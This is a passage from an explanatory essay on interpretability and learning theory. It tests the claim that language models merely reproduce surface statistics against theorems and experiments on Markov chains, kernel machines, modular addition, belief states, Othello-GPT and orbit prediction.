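Zekri and colleagues illustrate it with two symbols, 0 and 1, and a context of up to three symbols. There are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible sequences, so a table of all the moves has 14 rows and 14 columns. Only two moves are possible from each sequence (from 011, the chain can go to 110 or 111), so at most 28 of the 196 entries are non-zero. The researchers trained a small GPT-like network on a string of 40 digits, where each digit is 0 if the sum of the previous three is even and 1 if it is odd. (The paper prints 0 for both cases, apparently by mistake.) Then they gave the network all 14 sequences and filled in the table from its outputs.

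Eight of the rows are for full three-digit contexts. A machine could fill them from eight memorized answers, or it could add the digits and check whether the sum is even. Both methods produce the same Markov chain. A string that follows the rule exactly repeats itself after at most four digits, as in 00110011, so it contains at most four of the eight contexts, and a tally of it would leave the other rows blank. The network fills in those rows too, and calling the result a Markov chain doesn't explain how.

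The same gap is far larger in a real model. For GPT-3, Zekri and colleagues put the number of non-zero entries at about 10⁹⁶³², compared with about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens of training text. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, roughly one for every three training tokens, so it couldn't store the table entry by entry even if the table included only realistic contexts. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of realistic contexts as about $T \times b^{K-1}$, where b is the typical number of plausible next tokens. Even if b were only 2, there would be roughly 10⁶²¹ of them for GPT-3.

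GPT-3 must therefore compute the table's entries using a rule far more compact than the table itself. Calling GPT-3 a Markov chain correctly describes the table but doesn't specify that rule, which could still be a blend of counts.

### What the theorem is good for

The equivalence implies that if the program never stops generating, the frequencies of different sequences settle to values that don't depend on the prompt. The toy model took about 300 steps to settle at the usual temperature, and about 30 when Zekri and colleagues doubled it, because raising the temperature evens out the probabilities. The result is much less informative for a large model, because their bound on the settling speed depends on the smallest probability of getting from one full context to another in K steps. GPT-3 has about 10⁹⁶²⁸ full contexts, so that probability is at most 1 in 10⁹⁶²⁸, and the bound guarantees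 nothing until the model has written more than 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ tokens.

They also compare learning with counting. The amount of data that guarantees an accurate table by counting grows with the number of contexts, roughly $T^K$, while the amount in their guarantee for a language model grows only with T. This comparison favors the network because its guarantee assumes a perfect fit to the training data and averages the error over typical text, whereas the guarantee for counting depends on the rarest context. Their experiment is easier to interpret. They gave Gemma 2B, a small Google model, a record of a random walk among 700 positions, and it estimated the probabilities of the moves better than a count of the moves in that record. With three positions, the model and the count did about equally well. The model can't have been just counting the moves in its input, though a method that pooled counts from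 neighboring positions might have done as well.

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function from each context to a distribution over next tokens, and concludes that apparent reasoning reflects statistical regularities "rather than the implementation of explicit logical mechanisms". But a program that checks syllogisms by the rules of logic is also a Markov kernel. Given the premises and a proposed conclusion, it puts a probability of 1 on either "valid" or "invalid". It also meets Højer's standard of consistency, that changes preserving the logic of a problem should barely change the probabilities. So being a Markov kernel does not rule out reasoning. Højer has better evidence in experiments where irrelevant changes to a problem altered models' answers, but that evidence concerns the models tested and does not depend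 on the theorem.

Having a finite number of states limits what a model can compute. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) proves that a model with a finite context is equivalent to a finite-state machine. Such a machine can't, for example, check whether the brackets balance in strings of arbitrary length. A laptop with a fixed amount of memory has the same limit and still follows programs, so the limit doesn't show that a language model can't follow them.

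Outside storage removes the limit, and a model's own text can serve as that storage. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) let the context window move along a string while the model adds new tokens to the end. They found a set of 2,027 rules that simulates a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. They concluded that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro can follow these rules with a suitable prompt.

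### Networks as kernel machines

Another theorem seems to come closer to the inside of a network. A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input with examples from its training data:

$$y = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i) + b.$$

A kernel machine computes its output for a new input x from a weighted sum over the training examples, where K measures how similar x is to each example $x_i$ and $a_i$ is that example's weight. Gradient descent trains a model by nudging each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Domingos (2020) proves the claim in his title, *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, for any architecture. He describes kernel machines as simply memorizing the data, and thinks his result casts doubt on the common view that deep networks discover new representations.

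The proof follows a single training step. Each example pushes every parameter by an amount that depends on how sensitive the output for that example is to the parameter. The push then changes the output for x according to how sensitive *that* output is to the same parameter. Multiplying the two sensitivities and summing over all parameters gives the similarity of x to the example at that step. Adding up the steps gives what Domingos calls the path kernel:

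$$K(x, x_i) = \int \nabla_w y(x) \cdot \nabla_w y(x_i)\, dt.$$

Two inputs are similar, in this sense, if training on one tends to change the output for the other.

A model with one parameter shows how little the kernel form reveals about what a trained model contains. Suppose the model y = wx starts at w = 0 and is trained on the single example x = 2, y = 6. Gradient descent brings w to 3, so for an input of 5 the model gives 15. In kernel form, the similarity of 5 to the training example is proportional to 5 × 2 = 10, and multiplying that by a weight of 1.5 also gives 15. Comparing the input with the example and multiplying the input by three are the same function, but the trained model stores only the number 3.

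Large networks don't keep their training examples either, or a record of how their parameters changed, and they don't make these comparisons when they run. The theorem helps trace a prediction back to the examples that shaped it. It leaves open which inputs a network treats as similar, and the structure people are arguing about could be in those similarities. Domingos observes that the peaks of a sine wave can be far apart as inputs but close by this measure. In a network that had learned grammar, two sentences with the same structure might be close even if they had no words in common.

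The approximation also has limitations. Domingos acknowledges that his weights $a_i$ depend on the new input, unlike those in an ordinary kernel machine. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, add that his method gives a collection of kernel machines with no single kernel to analyze, and that the step sizes people use in practice introduce significant errors. They derive an exact version for classifiers and compute it for small networks. "Exact" here means that the network and the kernel machine give the same output for every input, as multiplying by three and comparing with an example did.

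### Attention as kernel smoothing

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks whose best-known operation is called attention. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and attention updates the vector for one token with information from the tokens before it. Shalizi (2023), in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, a set of working notes that he still updates, identifies this as kernel smoothing, a method that two statisticians published independently in 1964. An estate agent uses the same idea when she prices a flat by averaging the prices of other flats and giving more weight to similar ones:

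$$\text{estimate} = \frac{\sum_i y_i\, K(x_i, x_o)}{\sum_j K(x_j, x_o)}.$$

For the agent, $x_o$ is the new flat, the $x_i$ are the other flats and the $y_i$ are their prices. In attention, $x_o$ is the vector of the current token, the $x_i$ are the vectors it is compared with, and the $y_i$ are the information they contribute. K is the exponential of a similarity score that the network learns to calculate. If two tokens score 2 and 0, they get weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. These tokens come from the present input, so attention does not search through remembered training documents.

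Smoothing can pick out a single token as well as blend several. If two tokens have scores of 10 and 0, the first gets 99.995 percent of the weight, so the average effectively selects it. A network could use this to retrieve the subject of a sentence when predicting the form of a verb. Whether it does depends on its learned scores and its other operations. A transformer runs several smoothers side by side, passes the result through a small network of another kind, and repeats this unit many times.

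Shalizi, a statistician, found the existing explanations of attention opaque and understood it only when he recognized it as kernel smoothing, a tool he already knew. He sets "It's Just Kernel Smoothing" against "You Can Do That with Just Kernel Smoothing!?!" and, rather than belittle the models, points out that people worked on kernel methods for years without achieving anything comparable.

He makes his own case for the statistical view in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), a post on his blog, Three-Toed Sloth. He treats a prompt as a condition and the reply as a sample of the text that would probably follow it. Like the psychologist Alison Gopnik, he sees the models as a cultural technology, closer to a library catalog than to a mind. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job-application letter is drawing on the people who wrote hundreds or thousands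 of earlier letters. He also denies that the models are agents, or that they reason or plan.

The comparison with a catalog explains well where the content comes from. Shalizi says that the argument doesn't depend on the models' innards. This makes it robust, but it also means it can't rule out reasoning inside them. The text most likely to follow a new equation in a textbook is its solution, and a system that reliably samples such text needs some way to find the solution. His description also fits pretraining better than the reinforcement learning that comes later.

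Shalizi is more open-minded in his notes, where he calls it "a fascinating and important question" whether language models learn the structure of the process behind their data. He proposes an experiment to help answer it. Lempel-Ziv compression, the basis of the program gzip, builds a dictionary of repeated strings, and one can turn any such compressor into a next-symbol predictor. Shalizi would like someone to give a Lempel-Ziv predictor as much memory as a large language model, train it on the same text and put it in a chatbot. If the chatbot conversed and solved problems as well as the language model, the surface-statistics claim would look much more plausible. The closest attempt he has found used ordinary gzip, without the extra memory.

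### A grammar made of probabilities

Nested brackets are enough to show how a grammar can be probabilistic, which was Futrell and Mahowald's reply to Bolhuis and colleagues. This grammar has one symbol, S, and two rules for replacing it:

- S → ( S ) S, with probability 0.4
- S → nothing, with probability 0.6

The process starts with a single S and continues until every S has been replaced, and the result always has balanced brackets. The string (())() has three pairs, so producing it takes three uses of the bracket rule, each with probability 0.4. Each use removes one S and adds two, so seven S's appear in total. The four that don't become brackets disappear, each with probability 0.6. The probability of this sequence of steps is therefore 0.4³ × 0.6⁴, or about 0.0083. The grammar can't produce the string in any other way, so that is its total probability. An unbalanced string such as )(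 has a probability of zero. One could estimate the 0.4 by counting brackets in a sample of text, which would make the system statistical in the standard sense, but it would still strictly follow the rule that brackets must balance.

The grammar is also a next-token predictor. Reading from left to right, the next symbol is "(" with probability 0.4. With the remaining probability of 0.6, the next symbol is ")" if a bracket is still open, or the string ends if none is. The probability of (())() is therefore 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6, which is the same 0.0083.

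No n-gram model can match these probabilities, however far back it looks. Suppose it looks back k symbols. Compare a text of k opening brackets followed by k closing ones with a text that has one more opening bracket at the start. The last k symbols of both are all closing brackets, so the model must make the same prediction for both. But only the first text, which is balanced, can end here, and only the second can continue with ")", so the prediction must be wrong for at least one of them.

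The proof applies to any model with a fixed context length, including GPT-3, so it does not show that neural networks are better. The failure also matters less as the window grows. With k = 4, the grammar begins a string with five opening and four closing brackets about once in 750 times; with a window of 2,048 tokens, the equivalent case practically never occurs. How a model handles the strings that do fit matters more. A table for contexts of 20 symbols has about a million possible rows, while a procedure that adds one for every "(" and subtracts one for every ")" needs only one counter.

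Shalizi discusses a simpler example, the "even process", in which 1s come only in blocks of even length. Predicting it requires remembering only whether the current run of 1s is odd or even, but no finite window is always long enough to determine this. He writes that a Markov model can improve only by adding longer and longer contexts, "each as its own special rule". That is true of a model that looks up its predictions in a table, but a network with a window of 1,000 symbols could instead compute whether the run in its window is odd or even, and it would still be a Markov model. Shalizi says he has no idea what the example implies in practice.

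### Different mechanisms, same distribution

The bracket example is also a problem for enthusiasts, because it shows that even perfect prediction of text would not prove that a model had found the true process behind it. Two different machines gave (())() a probability of 0.0083. One builds nested structures with a grammar, while the other repeatedly tosses a biased coin and keeps count of the open brackets. They agree on the probability of every string, so nobody could tell from the strings alone which machine had produced them.

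In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) dispute the view, held by some researchers, that training language models to predict the next token approximates Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that would reproduce the data so far and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Zenil and colleagues argue that the training loss rewards only a match with the probabilities in the data, and that nothing in it lists programs or favors short ones. They allow that a network might learn to do something similar anyway, so their conclusion applies to the training objective and not to what networks can do.

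Their experiments are less decisive. In one, they defined 11,250 simple rules for generating binary strings, chose 48 of them, and tested how well several methods predicted the next 64 bits from the first 16. A small transformer got 54 percent of the bits right, little better than guessing, and recovered none of the 48 rules. A method that averaged over every rule compatible with the 16 bits got 75 percent. But this method had a list of rules that included the correct one, while the transformer had trained only on the 16 bits. A preference for short programs did not explain the advantage, since weighting the rules by program length lowered the score to 65 percent.

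Context-tree weighting, a purely statistical method, had an average loss of 0.81 on the next bit, against 6.89 for the transformer. Yet its longer continuations were no more accurate than the transformer's, so better prediction of the next bit had not brought it closer to the rule.

In another experiment they compared 26 language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, with a simple code that predicts each digit in a stream from how often it has appeared so far. A Solomonoff-style mixture that gave this code a tenth of its weight could never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits behind it. On each model's worst 24-digit stream, the best model was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. On longer streams, three models' deficits levelled off, as they would for a mixture that gave the code less weight. This is reasonable evidence that the models were not that particular mixture.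 But it doesn't show that they only count, because a system that only counted digits would have done about as well as the code.

The paper's subtitle makes a much stronger claim, that self-improvement and the Singularity are "not near" without "symbolic model synthesis". The paper argues that a model trained only to imitate its own output has no direction in which to improve. This is correct, but developers also train models on mathematics and code that a program can check, and the paper accepts such checks as a real source of improvement. It also counts any neural network that builds and tests explicit hypotheses as doing symbolic model synthesis, and its abstract already exempts the frontier systems Fable and Astra from the label "purely statistical". With a definition that broad, tests on streams of digits can't support a forecast of how near self-improvement or the Singularity is.

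Two networks can also produce similar outputs and differ inside. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that, like language models, turn each input into a final vector and compare it with a vector for every possible output. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors vary in enough directions, their final vectors must match up to an invertible linear transformation, such as a rotation. But the paper proves that the average difference between two models' predictions can be arbitrarily small even when no linear transformation aligns their final vectors. It also reports large mismatches of this kind between image classifiers that performed about equally well.

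Even exact agreement determines only the final vector, not the steps that led to it. To find those steps, researchers have to examine the network itself, which is easiest when the network is small and they chose the rules of its task, as with modular addition.

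## Experiments on small networks: one objective, several algorithms

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, where three hours after ten is one. Researchers use it to study neural networks because they know the right answer to every sum and can list every possible input. A small network can also learn it, so they may be able to work out what each part of the network does. They can then compare the network's procedure with the task it was trained on.

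### From memorizing to computing

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and keep the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The input is three tokens (the two numbers and an equals sign), and the network predicts the next token by assigning a probability to each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing.

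The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on unseen pairs, which means it had memorized the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen ones rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this kind of late jump "grokking".

By then the network was placing the numbers on circles. For a whole number k, called a frequency, it represents the number a by the angle 2πka/113. It combines the angles for a and b into the angle for their sum, and gives each candidate answer c a score of

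$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right).$$

At each frequency, the score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower otherwise. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.99. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, that wrong answer would score 1.4 in total and the right one 5.

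Nanda and colleagues checked this account by changing the network. They replaced 433 of its 512 neurons with the trigonometric formulas they had inferred, which raised the loss by only 3 percent and left the accuracy unchanged. When they removed everything except the five frequencies from the output, the loss fell by 70 percent. When they blocked the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of those frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the loss from random guessing (ln 113, or 4.73).

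They then tracked the procedure through training by removing the five frequencies from the output at each stage and measuring how much worse the network did on its training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes, removing them made little difference. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 it did more and more damage, so the network was changing its method even though its ordinary scores on both training and test pairs hardly moved. Test accuracy jumped afterwards, between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the network shed what it had memorized.

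A skeptic who said that the network had only stored its training answers would have been right at pass 1,400 but wrong at pass 14,000, even though the task was the same and the network got all its training pairs right both times. The change resembles the one from Evans's sentence speaker to his word speaker, except that the network's rules are about angles rather than words.

The change depended on weight decay, a part of training that steadily shrinks the parameters. Computing answers with the circles takes smaller parameters than memorizing them, so weight decay favors the circles. Without weight decay or something similar, the change never happened. With much more training data, performance on training and test pairs improved together, with no delay.

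### One sum, two procedures

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to add numbers on a circle. Both are easiest to follow on an ordinary clock, where 8 + 6 should give 2. If each number n is at an angle of 30n degrees on a circle of radius 1, then 8 is at 240 degrees, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180 degrees, with coordinates (−1, 0).

The Clock procedure adds the angles. Since 240 + 180 = 420, which is one full turn and 60 degrees, the answer is 2. A network has coordinates and not angles, so it has to multiply:

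$$x = (-0.5)(-1) - (-0.87)(0) = 0.5$$
$$y = (-0.87)(-1) + (-0.5)(0) = 0.87$$

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60 degrees, where the 2 is.

The Pizza procedure takes the average of the two points, which is (−0.75, −0.43). This midpoint lies inside the circle at 210 degrees. The midpoints for 1 + 1 and 0 + 2 lie at 30 degrees, on the same line through the center but on the other side. Every pair with the answer 2 has its midpoint somewhere on that line, and each of the other eleven answers has a line of its own. The network therefore only needs to find which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in. For this it can use absolute values, which ignore the side:

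$$|x| - |y| = 0.75 - 0.43 = 0.32$$
$$\frac{|x+y| - |x-y|}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{1.18 - 0.32}{1.41} = 0.61$$

The point (0.32, 0.61) is at about 63 degrees. The nearest number is 2, at 60 degrees.

The procedures give the same answer for this sum, but they have different weaknesses. The numbers 8 and 2 are opposite each other on the clock, so their midpoint is the center of the circle, which is on all twelve lines. The midpoint of 7 and 1 is also the center, although 8 + 2 is 10 and 7 + 1 is 8. Pizza therefore can't distinguish these sums, but Clock can.

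Zhong and colleagues looked for such differences in networks that add numbers from 0 to 58. One was a standard transformer, and the other had fixed attention weights, so it couldn't use attention to multiply. Both networks always gave the right answer. But when the researchers reduced the second network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent. For pairs of numbers a certain distance apart, accuracy fell to zero, as the Pizza account predicts. The complete network avoids these errors by using several circles, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may not be nearly opposite on another. The Pizza formula also accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in this network's output on each circle, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula. As the researchers gradually turned attention back on in new networks, the networks switched quite sharply from Pizza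 to Clock.

Later work disputes half of this result. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. They found that the activations of both, including the supposed Clock, formed the filled disc that comes from adding two points on a circle. They saw the same in many other networks they trained. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. Their finding also affects Nanda and colleagues' account of the middle steps, in which the network multiplies sines and cosines, but not the evidence for the circles or the five frequencies.

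An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), proposes that all these networks follow a single, more abstract plan, similar to the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 are enough to identify any number from 0 to 11. Similarly, each frequency narrows the answer down to a few candidates, and together the frequencies leave only one.

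Whether Clock and Pizza count as two algorithms in trained networks therefore depends on how finely one describes the steps, which was Piccinini's complaint about Marr's levels. Still, Zhong and colleagues measured differences between the two networks' outputs. Architecture also matters on either account. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues gave a network the two numbers side by side instead of adding their vectors, its activations formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the two angles separate.

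The networks that nobody has decoded may vary more than those that have been decoded. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to full accuracy had circular representations, compared with between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or looping curves in three dimensions. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) takes the circles as given and examines how they arise from random starting parameters, but they have been established only for some networks.

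### Tracking a hidden state

Sums have one right answer, whereas the next word of a text is usually uncertain. Other research keeps this uncertainty but uses data from a hidden Markov model, whose workings the researchers know. The model is a Markov chain that emits a token at each move, and the predictor receives the tokens but not the states.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) begins with a source that repeats a three-step cycle: a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. Suppose a predictor joins at an unknown point and receives 0 followed by 1. The random digit must be next, because no other place in the cycle allows 0 and then 1, so the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the predictor had received 1 followed by 0, the chances would also be equal, but because the source would be equally likely to emit its fixed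 0 or its fixed 1 next. The predictions differ for the token after next, which is certain to be 0 after 01 but has only a one-in-four chance of being 0 after 10.

A predictor that kept only its probabilities for the next token would lose this distinction and predict worse later. To predict as well as possible, a predictor must track how probable each hidden state is, given the tokens so far. Shai and colleagues call this set of probabilities the belief state, a technical term that doesn't imply belief in the ordinary sense. The argument holds strictly for networks that carry a fixed memory from one token to the next. A transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens at every step, so we need experiments to find out whether it represents belief states.

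Their main experiment used a source called Mess3, with three hidden states that each favor one of the tokens A, B and C. At each step the source stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the favored token of the state it is in with probability 0.85, and each of the others with probability 0.075. The correct beliefs after a few short sequences are:

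| Tokens so far | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| A | 85% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| A, A | 97% | 1% | 1% |
| A, B | 36% | 59% | 5% |
| B, A | 59% | 36% | 5% |

To get from the second row to the fourth, we first allow for a possible change of state, which turns 85, 7.5 and 7.5 into about 77, 11 and 11. We then multiply each figure by the probability that its state would emit a B (0.075, 0.85 and 0.075) and rescale the results so they add up to 100.

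Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict Mess3's tokens, then fitted a linear map from its activations, the lists of 64 numbers that the network computes as it runs, to the correct probabilities. The map's outputs formed the same fractal, even when the researchers fitted the map on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which probabilities went with which sequence, the outputs collapsed to the middle of the triangle.

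The Mess3 result isn't conclusive, because Mess3's next-token probabilities determine the belief state, so a network that represented only those probabilities would produce the same fractal. The researchers therefore also used a source that emits two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. The distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but poorly matched the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). This means the network had kept information that didn't affect its prediction of the next token.

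These networks were doing statistics in the textbook sense, since they inferred a hidden cause from noisy evidence. But the surface-statistics claim doesn't describe a network that represents two histories differently even though both lead to the same next-token prediction.

The theory specifies which information a good predictor needs but not the steps for computing it, so it is a description at Peacocke's level 1.5. Shai and colleagues write that they had not found a circuit that updates the beliefs. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found how a one-layer transformer updates them. The standard calculation updates the belief one token at a time, starting from the previous result, but the transformer's attention processes all the earlier tokens at once. Each token independently adds a correction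 to the starting belief, and the correction shrinks with distance. In one version of Mess3, in which the source moves to each of the other states with probability 0.15, every further step back multiplies the correction by 0.55. The sum is only roughly right, and the layer after attention makes it nearly correct.

This account predicted a failure that Piotrowski and colleagues then observed. If the source usually changes state, a recent A can be evidence *against* state A, so some corrections have to be negative, but attention weights can't be negative. A transformer with one attention unit learned an incomplete version of the triangle and made worse predictions. A transformer with two units used one for the positive corrections and the other for the negative ones.

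Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five such sources into one by giving every combination of their outputs its own token, 432 in all. The tokens don't show that there are five sources. A record of every joint combination of hidden states needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, whereas five separate records need two each, or 10. The trained networks used about 10, even when they had room for all 242. When the researchers made the sources depend on one another, separate records lost information and could no longer give the lowest loss. The networks still began with separate records and added dimensions only later in training.

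### Othello: a board built from many small rules

Board games are a step closer to language, because the board a network might represent is familiar and fairly complicated. In Othello, players place discs and flip any of their opponent's discs that they trap in a line between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves. They didn't give it the board or the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves.

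Li and colleagues could read from the network's activations which squares were empty and which held black or white discs. The network might not have used this information, so they also edited the activations to match a different board. The network's predictions then shifted towards moves that were legal on the edited board. This intervention is much stronger evidence than the reading alone that the network uses the information.

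Shai, Marzen and colleagues explain why one might expect this. Both players in Othello can see the whole board, so the current board determines which continuations are possible, and the belief states correspond to boards. They add that the full geometry for a realistic game would need more dimensions than the network has, so the network would have to compress it somehow.

A later analysis of the network's neurons, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), found many narrow rules, each covering a particular local pattern of squares and moves, but no general procedure for flipping discs. This is compatible with the earlier result because the network uses these rules to work out the board, though people sometimes present it as a refutation. The rules go well beyond counting which moves tend to follow which. They would probably still fail on rare patterns that a programmer's loop, which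 checks all eight directions from any square, would handle.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues are more skeptical in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They object that the result of reading activations depends on how the researcher describes the board, for example by black and white or by whose turn it is. To test a trained network on a new task, they give every board a random label, 0 or 1, retrain the network on a few examples and see how it labels the rest. If the network generalizes by board, it should give the same label to move sequences that lead to the same board, and often different labels to sequences that lead to different boards. In Othello, the networks instead tended to treat boards with the same legal next moves as if they were the same board.

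This limits what we can claim about the board representation, but it doesn't show that the representation is absent. Li and colleagues tested what the network uses to predict moves, and Vafa and colleagues tested what it most readily reuses after retraining. Shai, Marzen and colleagues' work on the source with 36 belief states suggests one way both results could hold. They found that the distinctions that don't affect the next token were spread across the layers but poorly represented in the last one. If Othello networks are similar, legal moves may be the easiest thing for the network to reuse after retraining. Nobody has shown that this explains the results.

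### Orbits without Newton

In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated many solar systems and trained a transformer on sequences of planets' positions. It predicted orbits well, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then retrained it on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet at each point, but its predictions were poor. When they searched for a formula that fitted the predicted forces, they got a different nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems, although Newton's law would have covered them all. They conclude that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics.

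This result challenges the assumption that accurate prediction requires a grasp of the underlying cause. But the network's training never required it to work out forces. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses and predicted them very accurately, decades before Newton's law. A network could do the same, and fitting an ellipse is a general geometric method that works for planets the network has never encountered. So the absence of Newton's law doesn't show that the network only retrieved or blended stretches of its training data.

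*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how positions were turned into tokens by Vafa and colleagues, who divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. The tokens start with random vectors, so bin 3,500 is initially no more similar to bin 3,501 than to bin 12, and the network has to learn from data which bins are neighbors. Liu and colleagues found that the released network had learned this only roughly. A linear readout recovered 86 percent of the variation in the true coordinates, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. Newton's law depends on the distance between two bodies, which a network can hardly calculate from such imprecise positions.

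They then gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, so that small errors would not build up. With a long context, these networks fitted ellipses to the whole past orbit, as Kepler did. With a context that covered only the immediate past, they represented forces. The reason is that in Newton's mechanics the next position depends on just the last two and the acceleration $\vec{a}$ that gravity causes:

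$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} + \vec{a}(\vec{r}_t)\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between observations. A network with a long record of the orbit can continue the curve, but one with only a few points has to work out how the planet is accelerating. Both kinds of network had the same task, predicting the next position. Liu and colleagues chose the short context because they already knew what Newton's law looks like, so they have shown that a transformer can arrive at forces with some help, which is less than showing that it would discover an unknown law.

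### When the objective changes the rule

A training objective doesn't determine which algorithm a network learns, but it can still make one algorithm more likely than another. Futrell and Mahowald point to two studies of how networks learn to turn English statements into questions. For example, "The dog will bark" becomes "Will the dog bark?" A learner could conclude that the first auxiliary verb moves to the front, or that the main clause's auxiliary does. Both rules work for simple sentences, but they give different results for "The dog that can swim will bark". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?", which is ungrammatical.

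In 2018, Thomas McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks, an older design, on data that fit both a rule based on word order and a hierarchical rule based on clauses. The networks learned the word-order rule. In 2025, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues used the same data but changed the objective from producing only the question to ordinary language modeling, which also requires predicting every token of the statement. With this objective, transformers learned the hierarchical rule.

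Futrell and Mahowald interpret this as learning from indirect evidence. The statements contain no questions, but they contain clauses within clauses, and representing that structure helps a network predict them. The network can then apply the structure to questions. Next-token prediction was the objective that led to the more abstract rule, although people cite it as a reason to expect only surface statistics. This was one task with artificial data, so it doesn't show that next-token prediction generally has this effect.

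### From toy networks to large ones

The addition network computes its answers by a general method, and this one well-understood case is enough to refute the claim that no next-token predictor can. But we can't infer from these experiments which method a large model uses for a particular task, including arithmetic, which researchers have studied in large models directly.

There are good reasons to be cautious about extending these results to large models. Nanda and colleagues trained their network for 40,000 passes over a few thousand sums, with weight decay strong enough to remove the memorized answers, whereas a large model is usually trained on most of its text only a few times. Their network performed one task with one circuit, and decoding it still took a great deal of manual work. The belief-state experiments of 2024 used sources with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens.

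Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tried to close part of this gap. Without further training, they gave six language models with between about 2 and 9 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, strings of 20,000 letters in the form "F Q V F Q". The strings came from 40 different hidden Markov models, 30 of which were designed for the study and so are unlikely to have appeared in the language models' training data. After 5,000 to 10,000 letters, the language models' predictions stopped improving, and a linear map could then recover the correct belief states from their activations. The best fit for each pairing of language model and hidden Markov model had an R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

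The outputs alone would have looked much less impressive. In all four families of sources, the larger Qwen model typically predicted about as accurately as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters, and the smallest Gemma model sometimes did no better than a rule that uses only the last one. Balcells and colleagues stress that equal accuracy doesn't show that a model follows such a rule. So they intervened, as Li and colleagues had done with Othello, by replacing the belief state in a model's later layers with that of a different sequence. The model's predictions moved towards those implied by the new belief. Inserting a random belief state did not have this effect.

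Some of the earlier doubts remain. The next-token probabilities are part of the belief state, and the researchers haven't settled whether the rest of it affects the models' later predictions. They also chose sources that the models could predict well. The models are full-sized, but the sources are still toys whose hidden states the researchers defined. Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary English text, so nobody can calculate the correct beliefs to compare with a model's activations.

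## Evidence from outputs: word counts against rules

Researchers can test the surface-statistics claim on ordinary English without knowing the hidden states behind the text or looking inside the model. They can count which words follow which in the model's training text and compare those counts with its predictions. They can also give the model tasks in which the familiar wording is the wrong answer.

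### Fitting n-gram rules to a network

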